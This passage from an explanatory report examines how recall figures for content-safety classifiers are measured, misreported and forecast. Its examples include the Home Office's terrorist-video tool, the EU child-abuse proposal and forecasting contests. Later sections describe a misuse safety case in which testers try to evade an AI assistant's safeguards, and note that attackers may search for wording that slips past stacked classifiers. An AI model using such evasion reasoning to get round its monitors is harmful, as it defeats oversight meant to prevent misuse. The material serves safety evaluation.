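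Even with perfect records, the ceiling can disprove a claim of high recall but can't confirm one, because it is high whether software misses little, users report little or the platform ignores their reports. As a rough illustration, Facebook's report for late 2025 lists 171.8 million actions the company took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms and 155,213 it took after legal notices from outside. Counting the actions that followed legal notices as the confirmed misses gives a ceiling of 99.9%, although Facebook puts its own recall at 52%. This calculation ignores most of the conditions above, since it mixes all types of content and leaves out ordinary user reports, but even a valid ceiling that high would rule out almost no claims about recall.

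Agarwal and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. They tested no platform and don't know whether the ceiling would often be low enough to matter. They propose that platforms declare a recall target in advance for a defined type of content, and publish their confirmed misses next to it. The DSA doesn't require such a target, and a platform that had to set one might choose a level it was sure to reach. It could also reduce its count of confirmed misses by acting on fewer user reports.

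## Forecasts and estimates by experts and officials

No study seems to have asked experts to forecast a content safety classifier's recall and then scored their answers against a measurement. Forecasting sites and surveys of moderation staff may contain predictions that someone could still score. Some companies have made internal estimates, such as the 3% to 5% in Facebook's leaked documents, but outsiders can't check them. The most similar forecasts that have been scored are about image recognition.

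### A forecast of robustness

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. They gave probability distributions, so the group could check their stated uncertainty as well as their central forecasts. These are the results for the first year:

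| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (image recognition) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress on the three capability benchmarks and overestimated it on the robustness benchmark, which tests whether a program still recognises a small picture after an attacker has slightly altered it. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The robustness result was inside the range, near the edge of their distribution.

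A miss of 3.8 points on one date is weak evidence that people generally overestimate robustness. The question was also about the best research system anywhere, while an operator wants to know about one particular classifier. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that classifiers will resist attacks better just because AI models are improving quickly. Steinhardt's 2023 follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, scored only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so it adds no second result on robustness.

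When AI experts made formal forecasts of AI progress in 2022, they seemed to do better than superforecasters, who have a strong forecasting record across many subjects. Steinhardt had previously thought, based on hallway conversations, that AI experts predicted progress even worse than the contest's forecasters. He suggests that effort and a small financial incentive may have helped the experts, or that those who took part were better than average. An expert's casual remark that a classifier "catches about 95%" may therefore be a poor guide to what the same person would forecast with some care.

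### The Home Office's 94%

In February 2018, the British government announced that the Home Office and the company ASI Data Science had developed a tool to detect Islamic State videos. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, tests showed that the tool could detect 94% of the group's propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy".

The 94% is a recall figure. The 99.995% is probably the share of harmless videos that the tool lets through, since the Home Office says that only 50 in a million randomly selected videos would need human review. Business Insider's *The UK government has developed AI so powerful it can block 99.99%* confused the two when it claimed in its headline that the tool could block 99.99% of Islamic State's propaganda videos. At the announced recall, the tool would miss 600 out of 10,000 such videos, rather than the one implied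 by the headline.

The Home Office doesn't say who ran the tests, how many videos they used or whether anyone independent has repeated them. It says only that the developers trained the model on more than 1,000 propaganda videos. If the test used 100 other propaganda videos, the 95% interval for recall would be about 88% to 97%. Confirming the false positive rate would take a much larger test. Even with no false alarms, testers would need about 60,000 harmless videos to show that the rate is below 50 per million.

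The source of the test videos may matter more than their number. Videos by one group probably share logos, music and narrators, so testing on videos from the training collection could overstate recall on later videos, as random splits did in Fomin's experiments.

The Home Office also predicted that platforms using the tool could stop "the majority of video propaganda" before it reached the internet. That depends on how many platforms install it, and the department's analysis found that the group's supporters had used more than 400 in 2017. If the platforms that receive half of all uploads installed the tool, it would stop at most 47% of all uploads, assuming a recall of 94%.

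### The European Commission's figures on child abuse

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would require online services to detect child sexual abuse material and grooming. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives figures for three tools:

| Tool | What it detects | Figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Copies of known images | False positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion | Testimony by its developer |
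| Thorn's classifier | New images | 99.9% precision and 80% recall | "Bench tests" |
| Microsoft's grooming tool | Text conversations | 88% "accuracy" | Microsoft's report on its own services |

Only the figures for the classifier from Thorn, a non-profit organisation, include recall. The Commission doesn't say who ran the bench tests, what images they used or whether anyone has repeated them. It nevertheless concludes that only 0.1% of the content the classifier flags will be harmless.

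That conclusion holds only if abuse material is as common in real use as it was in the test. If half of the test images showed abuse, the two figures imply a false positive rate of 0.08%. At that rate, about half of the flags would be correct if one image in 1,000 showed abuse, and about 9% if one in 10,000 did. Everyday pictures may be easier to classify than the harmless test images, so precision might fall less than this.

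The Next Web's *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with ‘99% precision’* (2020) reported a lower precision for Thorn's product two years earlier. The rise to 99.9% could mean that the classifier had improved, or only that Thorn was quoting its precision at a stricter threshold. Comparing recall at both settings on the same images would show which explanation is correct.

Microsoft's 88% is even harder to interpret. If the tool classified 88% of all conversations correctly, it would make 120,000 errors per million, nearly all of them false alarms because grooming is rare. Microsoft may instead have meant precision, or accuracy on a selected sample. Whatever it meant, the figure wouldn't apply to other companies, because each sets its own threshold for reviewing conversations.

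The European Commission argues that the organisations receiving reports would quickly notice a high error rate, and that human review brings the rate close to zero. Both arguments concern false alarms, so the share of abuse images that Thorn's tool missed, 20%, could grow without anyone noticing.

In an infographic published a year later, the European Commission (2023) put the accuracy of existing technologies at up to 99.9%. This matches Thorn's precision and may be the same figure, mislabelled as accuracy. An accuracy of 99.9% would be unimpressive, because a program that never flags anything would achieve it if one image in 1,000 showed abuse.

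The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) reviewed the proposal and was less favourable. It judged tools for known material accurate, but tools for new material and grooming "of substantially lower accuracy". The review doesn't include another measurement of Thorn's recall. Most outside groups would struggle to repeat Thorn's test because possessing the images is generally a crime.

### How a safety case uses detection rates

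A company can't tell from a recall figure how much harm its system might cause. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) present one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Like Anthropic's safeguards report, their argument relies on how long it takes to evade the safeguards.

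Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained over time. Each answer earns a score between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Instead of banning testers' accounts, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds the time needed to get a new account. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

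Recall affects risk through this delay. Suppose a company bans an account after three flags, and its classifier catches each attempt independently with probability r. Before one attempt gets through, an attacker loses on average

r³ / (1 − r³) accounts.

The attacker would lose about six accounts to bans at 95% recall and about one at 80%. If a new account takes nine days to get, the bans would delay the attacker by nearly eight weeks at 95% recall and just over nine days at 80%.

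The developer combines the delay with estimates of how long novices are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after that time. In the following invented example, 100 people try each year and the safeguards delay each of them by eight weeks.

| Time a person will spend | People | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unguarded | Success with it, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
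| 4 weeks | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 40 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 50 weeks | 10 | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| Expected successes per year | | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The unguarded assistant adds 2.1 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.3. Multiplying each figure by the harm from one success gives a risk the developer can compare with its limit. Nearly all the guarded assistant's added risk comes from the ten most persistent people, whom the safeguards barely slow down, so the result depends heavily on the estimated number of such people.

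Clymer and colleagues list conditions for the estimate to be cautious enough. For example, the testers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and the deployed safeguards must be at least as strong as the tested ones. The developer must also keep testing after release and respond before the estimated risk reaches the limit.

Some inputs come from surveys of experts, who can be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial with 153 novices. The trial tested whether access to language models in mid-2025 helped the novices with laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access would complete all three core tasks, but 5.2% did. Of those without access, 6.6% succeeded, compared with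 a forecast of 12%.

A safety case needs the same kind of estimate for its assistant without safeguards, although the trial didn't test a classifier and the researchers had removed the safeguards from some of the models. Overestimating the assistant's help, as these forecasters did, would probably make the safety case too pessimistic, which is the safer mistake, but underestimating how long attackers will persist would make it too optimistic.

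The median forecast was 40% among the virologists in the survey and 16% among the superforecasters. The groups were small, so the difference may be partly chance. The difference is in the opposite direction from the one in Steinhardt's comparison of experts and superforecasters on benchmarks, and neither comparison establishes which group would be better at forecasting a classifier's recall.

### Two layers that each catch 90%

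The hypothetical developer's assistant has one classifier that reads the request and another that reads the request together with the answer. A flag from either one blocks the exchange. Multiplying their separately measured miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their misses are independent.

Suppose each classifier has 90% recall on the same 1,000 harmful exchanges. The first misses 100. If the second misses 10% of those, ten get through and the system catches 99%. If the second misses half of them, 50 get through and the system catches 95%. The second classifier can have 90% recall in both cases, because in the latter it would miss only 50 of the 900 exchanges that the first one caught. In general,

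combined recall = 1 − (share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses).

Two classifiers that each catch 90% of harmful items will together catch between 90%, if they miss the same items, and 100%, if they have no misses in common. Overlap is likely when the classifiers were trained on similar data, or when an attacker looks for wording that evades both. A developer who assumes the misses are independent could expect 10 misses per 1,000 harmful items and get 50.

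Running both classifiers on the same items and counting those that both miss avoids the error for the items tested. The testers in the safety case attack both classifiers together, so their evasion times already reflect any overlap in what the classifiers miss.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose an expert forecasts that a classifier will catch 95% of a certain kind of jailbreak. In a test on 200 randomly drawn jailbreaks of that kind, the classifier catches 180, so measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The forecast is above the interval, so it was too high for that kind of jailbreak. It might still be right for easier ones.

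A smaller test might not settle the question. If the classifier caught 18 of 20 harmful items, measured recall would again be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 97%, which includes the forecast.

Forecasters can also express their uncertainty as a probability. Suppose one gives a 90% chance that the classifier will catch at least 190 of the 200, and another gives 40%. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the classifier catches 180, the first forecaster scores 0.81 and the second 0.16. A single score can reflect luck, so comparing the forecasters' skill takes many such forecasts.

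A forecast of recall is useful only if it specifies the conditions that have to match in any comparison of recall figures, including the definition of harm and the false positive rate. It must also specify how the testers will choose the items, how many they will use and who will label them. If attackers can adapt, the forecast needs to include how many attempts they get and what they can see. Even a question about a benchmark score can be open to dispute. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether a MATH score should count if the model had used a calculator.

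The European Commission predicted that the figures for Thorn's classifier were "very likely to improve with increased utilization and feedback", but gave no date, test set or size of improvement. A forecast that someone could score would be more specific, for example: "On March 1, 2027, version 2 of this classifier will flag at least 190 of 200 jailbreaks drawn at random from those reported to the company in February. Three reviewers will confirm each one under the current policy, and the threshold will be set to flag 0.1% of 10,000 random harmless conversations."
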